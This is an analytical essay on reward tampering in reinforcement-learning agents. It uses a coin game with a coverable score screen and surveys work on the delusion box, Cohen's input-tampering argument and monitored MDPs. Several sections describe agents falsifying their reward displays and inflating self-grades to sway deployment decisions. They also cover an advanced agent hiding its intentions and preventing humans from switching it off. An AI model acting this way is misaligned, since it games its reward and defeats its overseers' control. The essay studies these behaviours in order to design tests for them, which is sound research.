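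*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports a similar reading of agents that receive their last reward as an input. It concludes that the agents' internal state acts as a belief about which task they are facing, so the reward serves as evidence about the task.

We can describe the difference between depending on a score and pursuing it by what a tester changes. Let *o* be everything the agent sees apart from the score, and let *a* be an action.

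- **Dependence:** the agent's choice of *a* changes when the tester changes *d* and leaves *o* as it was.
- **Pursuit:** the agent's choice of *a* changes when the tester changes what *a* will do to *d*, and leaves its effect on the task and the reward as it was.

Atrey and colleagues tested the first but could not have detected the second, because none of their four changes let the agent repair or inflate the displayed score.

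### A more decisive test

A test for pursuit has to offer such an action and make the agent lose real reward by taking it. In the coin game, the tester can replace the cover that always reads 99 with a card that has a number printed on it. The agent can use four of its ten steps to fix the card over the screen, which leaves time to collect three coins instead of five. The tester first freezes the policy, so that the lost coins can't change the agent's behavior through training, and then varies the number on the card.

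| Situation at the start | An agent that wants coins | An agent that wants a high final reading | An agent that likes handling cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reads 6 | Leaves it | Puts it up (6 beats 5) | Puts it up |
| Card reads 4 | Leaves it | Leaves it (4 is less than 5) | Puts it up |
| Card has a window that shows the true score | Leaves it | Leaves it (3 is less than 5) | Puts it up |
| A card reading 0 already covers the screen, and removing it takes four steps | Leaves it | Removes it (3 beats 0) | Removes it |

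Two cards reading 6 and 4 make a better test than a single card reading 99. Both numbers are familiar from honest games and both are false this early in the game, so strangeness can't easily explain why an agent would put up one and not the other. An agent that cares about the reading throughout the game, and not only at the end, would accept a somewhat lower number, so the tester should try several. A card with flickering low digits would also be useful, because an agent could be drawn to change itself. Michaud and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the reward in Seaquest only had to detect that the score pixels had changed, and didn't have to read the digits.

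The number of coins an agent gives up to put up the card also matters. If it gave up none, an agent that wanted only coins would have no reason to avoid putting up the card, and might do it by accident. With cards that take two, four or six steps to put up, the agent gives up one, two or three coins. An agent that puts up a card reading 6 when doing so loses it one coin, but not when it loses three, gives some weight to coins and some to the display.

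Training has to prepare the agent for the test without teaching it whether to follow the displayed score. Some training games should contain fake coins, so that the agent has a reason to watch the screen. The test games should contain only coins that the agent can recognise as real, so that it gains no information by repairing the display. The agent also needs to be familiar with cards and know what they do. It could learn this from a gate that has coins behind it and opens when a camera reads a particular number. That number should be low as often as high, since otherwise the agent would learn to prefer high numbers. If an agent never learns to use a card at the gate, leaving the score alone in the test is not evidence about whether it follows the score.

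An agent might put up a card reading 6 because it thinks this will earn it six coins, not because it wants a high reading. The tester can check for this by covering the screen with a card in a game with fake coins. An agent that understands the card will stop using the screen to tell real coins from fakes. If it keeps using the screen this way, it doesn't know that the reading is false, and it uses the card because it is mistaken about the world.

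A test should compare separately trained agents, because fifty games played by one network reveal little about what training usually produces. Some of these agents should train with a screen whose number is unrelated to the reward. If they put up the high card as often as the others, the habit doesn't come from the link between score and reward.

A display test could use the same statistical safeguards as *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), with the threshold between the 4 card and the 6 card as its prediction. That study trained agents with 20 random seeds in each of two conditions, with and without a button that was free to press and produced reward directly. Its protocol fixed the prediction, a collapse in performance, before data collection and allowed no fallback if the prediction failed. It also defined "wireheading-like" in advance. Performance had to fall at least 0.05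 below that of agents trained on the task alone, and the median agent had to press the button more than once per episode throughout the last tenth of training. Pressing the button changes the underlying reward, so the study concerns a different kind of tampering.

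## When would an agent change the display if the real reward stays the same?

In the coin game, covering the screen lowers the agent's reward from 5 to 3 and raises the final reading from 5 to 99. The learning algorithm uses only the counter, so it treats covering the screen as a mistake. Whether it ever corrects that mistake depends on when the agent first gets the chance to cover the screen and what it can find out by trying.

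### How training responds to tampering

If the agent has always played honestly, REINFORCE's baseline is 5. A play with the screen covered then gets a multiplier (reward minus baseline) of 3 − 5 = −2, so the update makes covering less likely. If the same four steps instead fixed the counter itself at 99, the agent would see the same 99 on the screen, but the multiplier would be 99 − 5 = +94 and the update would make those steps much more likely.

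Africa and Ting prove that tampering with the reward beats any honest action if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tampering action is always available and always brings a reward of 1, and honest actions bring at most *r*, where *r* is less than 1. The advantage is at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent cares about the future. Fixing the counter at 99 meets these conditions, but covering the screen doesn't because it adds nothing to the reward.

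The strength of the correction depends on how often the agent tampers. Let *q* be the probability that it covers the screen in a given play, and let the baseline equal its average reward, 5 − 2*q*. Covering then gets a multiplier of −2(1 − *q*), and honest play gets +2*q*. If a single parameter, the log-odds of covering, controls the choice, its average change per play is

learning rate × −2*q*(1 − *q*).

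The correction is strongest when the agent covers the screen half the time. It is about 25 times weaker when the agent covers the screen in one play in a hundred, and it is zero when the agent never or always does so. If the agent never covers the screen, there is no tampering to correct. If it always does, its baseline has fallen to 3, and each new act of tampering only matches that baseline. Training can remove the habit only if the agent sometimes tampers during training and sometimes doesn't.

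If the cover took no time, the agent would still collect five coins, so training would not correct it. Africa and Ting tested a similar case, in which models graded themselves but earned reward for accuracy. Their self-grades on news summaries still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 (about 0.92 when the grade set the reward), but on arithmetic and on classifying film reviews the grades roughly matched the accuracy or fell short of it. An inflated grade did not reduce the model's reward in that condition, so nothing in training consistently pushed the grade down. Part of the 0.55 gap may also come from how accuracy was measured, since a good summary can differ from the reference.

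Whether an agent tampers can also depend on which actions are available to it at the time. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent whose designers want an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a reward button whenever an apricot appears there. In the toy version, the designers first restrict the agent's outputs to a narrow range in which only a real apricot brings the reward. They later lift the restriction, which gives the agent easier ways to get the reward. *Environmental goals* predicts that an agent trained by current methods would produce apricots at first and then switch to the easier options, but it describes the problem as untested.

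The same delay affects a display-seeking agent in the coin game differently, because no update corrects the agent while the cover is out of reach. If training continues once the cover is within reach, the habit should fade because each use of the cover loses reward, but it stays if the designers freeze the policy before then. With Arbital's apricots, further training would instead reinforce the fakery, because a faked apricot earns real reward. Freezing a policy stops it from learning to tamper with its reward, but also preserves any tendency it already has to seek a high reading.

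Even when tampering lowers total reward, a learning algorithm may fail to find the better policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned reward when the sum of their squares fell. That sum started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 this way in an episode. It could earn up to 1 more by solving a puzzle with a key and a locked door. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

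The best policy always included solving the puzzle. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a route that solved it and earned more than 0.75 in total, and the best routes used the reset once or twice. Yet agents with the reset kept behaving almost randomly and learned to solve the puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. When each press of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned to solve the puzzle in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they did so in only 3 of 20.

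The reset changes the underlying reward, so it isn't display tampering. But the result is a reason not to assume that agents will unlearn an act just because a better policy exists. Covering the screen is more like the press with a 0.1 penalty than the one with no penalty, because every attempt loses reward and gains none. Training is therefore more likely to correct it, provided the agent tries it during training.

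### Three agents and one cover

A planner predicts and compares the results of its actions, so it can decide to cover the screen without ever having done so before. What happens next depends on what it can observe.

Take a planner that wants reward and receives the counter's final value after every play, separately from the screen. It knows how much reward it got, but not why. The counter and the screen have always agreed, so its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: either the coins determine its reward, or the number on the screen does. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the screen. If the screen does determine the reward, covering it brings 99 instead of 5, a gain of 94. If the coins do, covering it loses 2. One trial is worthwhile when

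*p* × 94 > (1 − *p*) × 2,

which holds when *p* is above 2/96, or about 2.1 per cent.

This calculation counts only one play. A planner with *N* plays ahead could use the discovery in all of them, so the possible gain grows to 94*N* while the loss from the trial stays at 2. With 100 plays ahead, a probability of about 1 in 4,700 is enough to justify the trial.

In the trial, the screen shows 99 but the reward is 3. This rules out the screen hypothesis, so the planner goes back to collecting coins. It tampered with the display only once, to learn about its reward, but a tester who saw only that play could easily mistake it for a display-seeking agent.

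Now remove the separate reward. The planner still wants to raise whatever quantity its designers care about, but the screen is its only evidence of what that is. It covers the screen and sees 99. It expected to see 99 whichever hypothesis was true, so the odds do not move:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × 1/1.

The planner learns nothing from the trial, so *p* stays the same. If *p* was above 2.1 per cent, the planner covers the screen again in the next play and every play after that. If *p* was lower, the planner never covers the screen. A longer future therefore doesn't lower the threshold for this planner. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about an agent that believes its designers' aim is to send the reward: "no observation can refute that".

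The third agent already seeks a high reading, and its policy is frozen, so playing doesn't update it. It has no hypothesis to test and covers the screen in every play.

| Agent | What it learns from covering the screen | What it does afterwards | Coins lost over 100 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that receives the counter's value | The screen does not determine its reward | Collects coins | 2 |
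| Planner that sees only the screen, *p* above 2.1 per cent | Nothing | Covers the screen every time | 200 |
| Planner that sees only the screen, *p* below 2.1 per cent | Never tries it | Collects coins | 0 |
| Frozen display-seeking policy | Nothing | Covers the screen every time | 200 |

All of this assumes that nobody else acts on the reading. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate a self-grade to influence people's decisions, such as whether to deploy it, even if the grade has no effect on its reward. In the coin game, a supervisor who can't see the counter might grant a second play to any agent whose screen shows more than 50. Covering the screen would then earn 3 coins in the first play and 5 in the second, a total of 8, while honest play would earn 5. A pure reward maximiser that counts both plays would cover the screen, even though it doesn't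 care about the number on it. If the training return also spans both plays, the updates would reinforce the habit.

### The box and the camera

In Cohen and colleagues' example of the box that displays how good the world is, the reward is whatever number the camera sees, so a false reading does pay. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the agent's reasoning. Its past rewards fit two hypotheses:

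- **The distal model:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The proximal model:** reward equals the number the camera sees.

The names refer to how far each cause is from the agent's own computation. The two models make identical predictions as long as nothing blocks the camera. The agent can test which one is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal model, and its best plan becomes controlling what the camera sees.

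In the coin game, the same experiment instead rules out the screen as the source of reward. The agent's curiosity is dangerous in only one of the two cases, but the agent may be unable to tell which case it is in until it tries the experiment.

After ruling out the screen, an agent can still test other hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen notes that there is a whole series of proximal models, such as one in which reward equals the number that travels down a wire after software has read the camera image. Likewise, the planner can test whether its reward comes from the coins or from the counter's memory. If it finds a way to overwrite the counter, that test succeeds, and the gain of 94 is real.

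One of the interviewers suggested that the designers could show the agent during training that the paper doesn't count, by holding up false numbers themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the agent could keep the proximal model by adding a small exception, so that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such exceptions might make the model so complicated that the agent dismisses it, and he would like researchers to find out whether this works. A demonstration is more useful to an agent that receives the counter's value separately, because it can see that the reward stays the same when the screen changes.

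### Testing the six assumptions

Cohen allows that some agents might not run the paper experiment. His essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists the six assumptions of the original paper and gives odds that each one fails. His odds are deliberately optimistic. They apply to very advanced agents that plan over the long term and whose builders do nothing special to avoid the problem.

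| Assumption | What it means in the coin game | Cohen's odds that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It considers that the screen might determine its reward | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It weighs a gain of 94 against a loss of 2 | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
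| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | *p* is not tiny from the start | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| Testing the two models is cheap | A trial costs two coins | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | It can find a way to cover the screen and keep it covered | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
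| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | It can stop people from removing the cover | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

The assumption about bias depends most on the setting. Cohen expects it to fail for an agent that has only played chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a short description of that agent's world, while the proximal model has to include a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. An agent that works in the real world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little to its description of the world. Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed such reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be dogmatic in general and therefore less competent.

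The coin game gives a rough estimate of how much bias would be enough. AIXI's starting probability for a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. The threshold of 2.1 per cent is odds of 1 to 47, or between five and six halvings, so a planner with a single play ahead would test the screen hypothesis if it took up to five bits more to express than the coin hypothesis. With 100 plays ahead, the planner that receives the counter's value would test it with up to twelve extra bits. These limits are small for a hypothesis that involves a planet and a memory cell, but a hypothesis about a number in the corner of the screen might well fall within them.

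Whether the experiment is worthwhile for an agent depends on how far ahead it looks. Covering the screen takes four steps, so an agent that cares only about the next two would never start. Cohen likewise expects an agent that cares about only a few future rewards to avoid the experiment, because it would take up too much of the time the agent cares about. In the essay he adds that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment at all. Stopping learning therefore keeps an agent from discovering tampering by experiment, but it doesn't prevent tampering by an agent that was already pursuing a high reading when its learning stopped.

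Cohen has constructed a pessimistic agent that departs from rational planning by design. It judges each plan by the worst result among the models it still finds plausible. As long as it finds the coin hypothesis plausible, it assumes that covering the screen would bring a reward of 3 and leaves the screen alone, even if it thinks a reward of 99 is more likely.

The last two assumptions concern whether the agent can keep the gain. Cohen said small-scale tampering is a poor way to get reward over the long term because people would notice and switch the agent off. He expects a sufficiently advanced agent to hide its intentions until it can secure the camera permanently, and to spend resources even to cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. His argument moves in this way from tampering with a piece of paper to a catastrophe for humanity, although one critic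 objected that this conclusion needs more than the six assumptions.

Cohen also doubts that weaker agents would tamper in harmful ways, for the same reason. The argument is persuasive for agents that plan around human intervention, but simpler agents can tamper without such a plan. Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades through ordinary training updates, and the coin game ends after ten steps, before anyone could intervene.

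The critics' most serious objection was that an agent can form hypotheses about the origin of reward without being committed to pursuing it. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* had already started this dispute. One critic imagined a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines it because he knows it would change what he wants.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early what counts as success in each game, guided only by the reward it observes, such as the score. He considers this equivalent to deliberately maximising reward. In the interview, he applies the argument to an agent that learns to attend to the score in a Mario game, and expects it to interfere with its view of the score if it is convinced that it should maximise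 the score.

The video-game argument shows that a good player must use its score, but it needs a further premise to show that the player would value a false score. As a critic replied, a player can learn the rules from the score and still not want points from cheating.

Another critic noted that an agent that tampers with its score will do worse at the games than one that likes to win. In the coin game, training therefore favours the agent that likes to win whenever the cover is available. In Cohen's box example, training favours tampering instead, because the piece of paper raises the reward.

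### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked more broadly which goals would lead an ideal planner to falsify its own observations. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. The agent can program the box to replace each observation from the environment with another. Until the agent does so, the box passes observations through unchanged.

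They compared four agents, all variants of AIXI with different goals. They present their conclusions as "arguments" and not as theorems.

The **reinforcement-learning agent** maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ its expected reward without the box. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Doing without it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent must therefore use the box once

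P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 67 per cent. If we rescale the coin game so that 99 counts as 1, honest play has r̄ = 5/99 and the threshold is 51 per cent, far above the 2.1 per cent calculated earlier. It is higher because Ring and Orseau's cautious bound allows that honest play might earn the maximum reward if there is no box, and that trying to use a missing box might earn nothing. The coin game's planner can use the actual rewards, 5 for honest play and 3 for a failed trial, so it takes the risk at a much lower probability.

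The **goal-seeking agent** wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, and judges success by its observations. It uses the box to produce the observations that signify success. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If the honest route takes ten steps and producing the false observations takes four, the false route needs only a 2^(4 − 10) chance of success, or about 1.6 per cent, to be worth as much as the honest one.

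The **prediction-seeking agent** scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, which removes the surprises of the real environment.

The **knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. The box can only show what the agent has programmed it to show, so constant use would stop the agent from learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. In the coin game, such an agent might cover the screen once to see what happens, but it would then have a reason to remove the cover.

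These results apply to agents whose goals depend on what they observe. The reinforcement-learning agent in this set-up corresponds to the planner that counts the number on the screen as its reward, not to the one that receives the counter's value through a channel it can't alter and gains nothing from a false number on the screen.

When the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box, it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer receive accurate information about the world.

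Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their programs. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box output zero at every step. The reinforcement-learning agent can already give itself the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is replaced. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still see the world, so it can watch for threats while the box keeps outputting 1.

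## What changes when the score can be read only by pausing?

The screen in the coin game is always in view, so the agent can look at it without effort. In some video games, the player has to pause to see the full score. Hubinger raised a similar case when he asked about agents that must work for leaked information about their reward. When an agent must give up time or effort to get a reading, the amount it is willing to give up is evidence of how much it values the reading.

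The effect depends largely on whether the learning algorithm receives reward that the agent doesn't read. In *ordinary training*, the algorithm receives the reward at every step, whether or not the policy reads it. Pausing then helps only a policy that can use the reading later in the same episode. In *training on readings*, the algorithm learns only from the readings. A household robot whose owner supplies the reward is in this position whenever the owner is out.

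### What a reading is worth

Suppose an agent has ten steps and two machines. Machine A gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Machine B gives either 1 on every step or 0 on every step, and a coin toss at the start of the episode decides which. A counter adds up the rewards, and the agent can read it only by using a step to pause.

An agent that never reads the counter earns 5 on average, whichever machine it uses. An agent that tries B once, pauses to read the counter and then uses the better machine earns

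0.5 + 0 + 8 × 0.75 = 6.5.

The 0.75 is the average of 1, if B pays, and 0.5, if B doesn't pay and the agent goes back to A. In an episode of *T* steps, the gain over never looking is

0.5 + 0.75(*T* − 2) − 0.5*T* = 0.25*T* − 1,

so pausing pays only in episodes of more than four steps. A second pause would tell the agent nothing new. It would waste a step worth 0.75 on average and bring the total down to 5.75.

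In ordinary training, the pause is useful only because B changes between episodes. If B always gave a reward of 1, the policy would learn through the updates to use B from the first step and earn 10, and every pause would be a waste.

The policy also has to learn both to pause and to act on the reading, and pausing alone loses reward. A policy that tries B, pauses and ignores the reading earns only 4.5. If it acts on the reading in a fraction *u* of its plays, it earns 4.5 + 2*u* on average, which beats never pausing only when *u* is above a quarter. Below that level, REINFORCE makes pausing rarer, so a policy could stop pausing before it has learned to act on the reading.

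When an agent is trained on readings, one pause can be worth far more, because what it reveals would otherwise stay unknown in later episodes too. If B is the same in 100 episodes of ten steps each, a single pause in the first episode raises the expected total from 500 to 749.

### Paying to see a reward

The simplest formal model of this problem is active reinforcement learning, which Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, describe in a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a query cost *c* to see the reward for it. The agent earns the reward either way. Its aim is the highest total reward minus the total paid for looking. For a bandit game of *n* pulls, where μ* is the average payoff of the best lever, the quantity to minimise is

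regret = expected sum over all pulls of (μ* − reward + *c* × *Q*),

where *Q* is 1 if the agent looks on that pull and 0 if it doesn't.

In this model, looking costs money but takes no time. In the machine game, the agent would see B's payment as soon as it tried B, and the gain from looking would be 0.25(*T* − 1) − *c*. With ten steps, looking is worthwhile if *c* is below 2.25. The model also lets the agent see only the reward for its current action. A pause screen with a running total shows more, since a player can look several steps later and still see what they earned.

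The best strategy in such a bandit game is to look for a while and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues argue that if the agent doesn't look, it reaches the next pull with the same information and less time to use a new reading, so a reading that wasn't worth taking before can't be worth taking now.

Having to give up reward for each reading makes learning harder. In the worst case, regret grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit game. For 10,000 pulls, ignoring constants, regret would be about 464 rather than 100. The difference comes from levers with nearly equal rewards. In an ordinary game, an agent loses very little by pulling the slightly worse lever while it learns which is better. In the active version, it loses *c* for every reading, however close the levers are.

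Common exploration methods don't help an agent decide when to look. Many make the agent optimistic, so it overestimates actions it knows little about and tries them. But pulling a lever and looking is always worse by *c* than pulling the same lever without looking, so an optimistic agent never has a reason to look. An agent that considers the value of only one reading at a time stops looking too soon, because a single reading rarely changes which lever seems best.

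Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many readings in a row would bring the second-best lever's estimated average up to the best one's. The agent takes a reading if the total penalty for that many readings is less than some multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In the machine game, one reading is enough to decide, and committing without it loses 0.25 per step on average, so the rule gives nearly the same threshold as the exact calculation. In tests with 10,000 pulls and penalties of 2 and 50 per reading, the rule never quite beat the other methods, but its performance was less sensitive to changes in the penalty.

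In tasks with many situations, the agent also has to decide where to look. A reading is worthless in a situation that the agent can't avoid. For example, every game of chess starts from the same board, so knowing the reward for being there changes no decision. Krueger and colleagues built a long corridor that forks at the end, where only the last two positions are worth reading. Over 4,096 episodes, methods that estimated the value of each reading separately did better in this corridor than methods that read every position equally often. In a plain corridor of ten positions, the same methods took too many readings and fell behind. An agent that never looked did remarkably well there when the penalty for each reading was set to the higher of two values.

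Another approach is to search through simulated futures. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives an algorithm that does this and, in the limit, performs as well as any agent could with the same prior beliefs.

### When looking takes more than a payment

A robot may have to walk to a sensor, press a button or wait for someone to come home before it can see its reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of the loop between agent and environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards:

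- **Environment:** the agent takes an action such as moving left, and earns an environment reward, rE.
- **Monitor:** the agent may also take an action such as asking for a reading. It receives a monitor reward, rM, which is negative if looking has a price. The monitor's state might be "on" or "off".
- **Reading:** the agent sees either a number or a blank, depending on rE and on the monitor's state and action.

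Even when it sees blanks, the agent should maximise the discounted sum of rE + rM, in which later rewards count for less. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can always get a reading by taking a fixed penalty.

The monitor changes what the agent sees without changing the underlying reward, so a robot that spills water while its owner is out has still done badly. The environment reward therefore measures task performance, separately from any penalty for looking. When the reading is blank, the designers have to decide what number to use as the underlying reward.

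A bad rule for filling in unseen rewards can make the agent avoid looking. In one example, travelling between places A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, while a round trip between B and C totals 0. Looking carries no penalty. If the algorithm counts every unseen reward as 0, the agent can look only on the +2 leg. The round trip between A and B then appears to total 2, which is better than the trip between B and C, although it really totals −8.

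Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling blanks in a nine-cell grid where the goal is worth 1, penalty cells are worth −10 and each reading subtracts 0.2. The best policy goes around the penalty cells to the goal and takes no readings. In all 100 runs, agents that counted blanks as 0 crossed the penalty cells without taking a reading, then took one as they reached the goal. Their update counted reaching the goal as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with a reading and as 0 without one.

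Agents that skipped the update whenever the reading was blank ended up asking for a reading on every step, because they learned only from steps with a reading. Agents that learned a model of the reward filled each blank with the model's prediction. These agents learned the best policy and stopped asking for readings.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) repeated the comparison with neural networks, which can handle far more situations than a table. They trained agents to water eight plants in a room of 100 cells. An agent gained 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering, 0.2 for spilling water on the floor, and 0.2 for each reading. They ran ten seeds of each method for ten million steps.

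| What the algorithm does with a blank | Small grid (Parisi and colleagues) | Plant watering (Mohammedalamen and Bowling) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Looks only when the reward is positive | Looks all the time |
| Skips the update | Looks on every step | Looks only when watering |
| Fills in a learned prediction | Stops looking | Soon stops looking |

Results for the reward model were consistent across both studies, and its agents came close to the best possible return in the plant room. The other two methods led agents to look needlessly in both studies, but in different patterns. The plant agents that counted blanks as 0 looked all the time. The value of the readings can't explain this, because each reading taken while walking carried a penalty of 0.2 and showed only a 0.

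### The button and the two coins

A reward model is useful only if the agent observes rewards often enough to train it. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show how exploration can fail in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the small coin. It earns the reward for any coin it collects, but sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its total reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button at some point to discover this.

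An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are very valuable. Going left without pushing the button looks best, because the left coin is closer and pushing the button would lower its total reward. The left coin is worth little, but the agent sees a blank when it collects the coin, so nothing lowers its estimate. It makes the same choice in every later episode. If the reward were visible without pushing the button, optimism would have worked, because the agent would have seen the small reward, lowered its estimate and tried the other coin.

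The 2024 algorithm avoids the trap by exploring without regard to reward. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation, including whether the monitor was on, and makes the least-tried combination its next target. At step *t*, if the target has been tried *N* times, the agent heads for it when

log *t* / *N* > 0.01,

and otherwise follows the policy that currently looks best. A separate table records how to reach each target quickly. The agent can always tell whether it has reached a target, so blank readings don't interfere with this table. Sooner or later the agent collects both coins with the monitor on.

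Parisi and colleagues tried this on eight small environments, testing each with rewards fully visible and with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. To see the reward under the others, the agent had to ask, push a button, pick the one available expert out of four, or carry out a sequence of actions in the right order. Across 100 seeds, their method was the only one that found the best policy in the great majority of runs with every monitor. Its advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a current keeps pushing the agent back.

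In an empty 36-cell grid where the agent could ask for readings, the method asked in about 7,500 of 15,000 training steps, and it was still asking after its best policy no longer needed readings. This follows from its exploration rule. The grid has 36 × 5 × 2 = 360 combinations of cell, movement and whether to ask. With natural logarithms, bringing the rule's ratio down to 0.01 for all of them would take at least 470,000 steps.

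Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, direct the looking more narrowly. Their agent learns a model of the environment and the monitor, and has two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it pursues reward. In "observe" episodes, it tries to see rewards that it has never seen, and it gradually gives up on those that stay blank. After *n* failed attempts at a reading, its upper estimate of the chance of getting one is

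1 − e^(−*b*/*n*),

where *b* sets how persistent it is. With *b* = 3, the estimate is 95 per cent after one failure, 9.5 per cent after 30 and 1 per cent after 300. The number of "observe" episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so with natural logarithms about seven of the first thousand would be of this kind.

This algorithm did better than the 2024 one on 43 of the same 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well on the other five. In another test, the button worked badly, and readings appeared only 5 per cent of the time when the monitor was on. The agent still learned the right policy, but much more slowly. When Kazemipour and colleagues told it in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30 per cent fewer steps.

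### Rewards that the agent can never read

The agent can never observe some rewards, whatever it does. For example, a camera may not cover the whole house, or an owner may never be home in the evening. The agent then can't learn the best policy however much it explores, because the same readings fit many different rewards.

Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. In one of their environments, some cells carried a reward of −10 that never appeared, even with the monitor on. Their agent learned to avoid those cells, but the 2024 algorithm kept visiting them because it had started with random guesses about their rewards and no reading ever corrected it. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic starting guesses would have fixed this in the long run.

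Pessimism can lose an agent a lot of reward. Suppose machine B can never be read and machine A gives a reward of 0.1 a step instead of 0.5. B is worth 0.5 a step on average, but an agent that assumes the worst treats it as worth 0 and stays with A, losing 0.4 a step on average.

The agent can instead generalise from rewards that it can read. In one of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, readings appeared only in the left half of the plant room. The agents watered the plants on the right just as well, and the reward model's error there was 1.004 times its error on the left.

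The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering one gave a reward of −1. The agents watered them about as often as the plants, although cacti looked different. The ratio of the error on the right to the error on the left rose to more than two billion, mostly because the error on the left was so close to zero. Predicting +1 when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

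To make agents more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models with different starting values. The models' predictions tended to be similar for familiar plants and different for new ones. At each update, the researchers drew ten models at random and used either the average of the five that gave the policy the worst results or only the single worst. The ordinary agent had watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode, with wide variation between runs. Both cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered ordinary plants more often than the ordinary agent did.

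### What an agent's looking says about its aims

In the machine game, a reward-seeker pauses once and then stops looking. The agents with reward models behaved similarly: they gave something up to get readings while they had something to learn, then stopped. An agent that values seeing high numbers should keep pausing after it has nothing left to learn. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested an agent trained to want high readings for their own sake.

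Suppose the agent already knows that B pays 1 a step, and wants to maximise the sum of all the numbers it sees. If it plays for *m* steps and then pauses for the remaining 10 − *m*, it sees the number *m* on every pause, and the sum is

*m* × (10 − *m*).

The sum is highest at *m* = 5, so the agent spends half the episode looking at its score and earns 5 instead of 10. An agent that only wants to see a high number at the end plays for nine steps and pauses once. An agent that wants the final reading to be high, whether or not it looks, never pauses and behaves exactly like a reward-seeker. Repeated pausing can therefore reveal only some display-seeking agents.

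The agents that counted blanks as 0 in the small grid come closest to the expected behaviour. They gave up reward to read high scores and left low scores unread. But they are weak evidence that display-seeking arises by itself, because the algorithm gave them credit for a reward only if they had read it, so for them a high reading was the same as a high underlying reward. In ordinary training, every needless pause loses reward, so the updates discourage it.

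An agent may also look repeatedly for reasons other than pursuing the reading. The agents that skipped blanks looked on every step because they had learned nothing about acting without a reading, and the 2024 explorer kept looking because its schedule required it. If B could change during an episode, even an agent that pursued only the reward would have reason to check again. A tester should therefore freeze the policy and use machines that the agent knows to be constant.

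Offering the agent a choice of readings would also help. One screen could show a total that the agent already knows is 8, and another could show whether an untried machine gives any reward, which it probably doesn't. An agent that seeks information should open the second screen, while one that enjoys high numbers should open the first.

If the coin game's screen lit up only during a pause, an agent that still wanted the largest sum of numbers seen would have a reason to tamper. Playing honestly, it can get at most 12, for example by collecting two coins and looking six times. If it spends four steps covering the screen and six looking at it, it sees 99 six times, for a total of 594.

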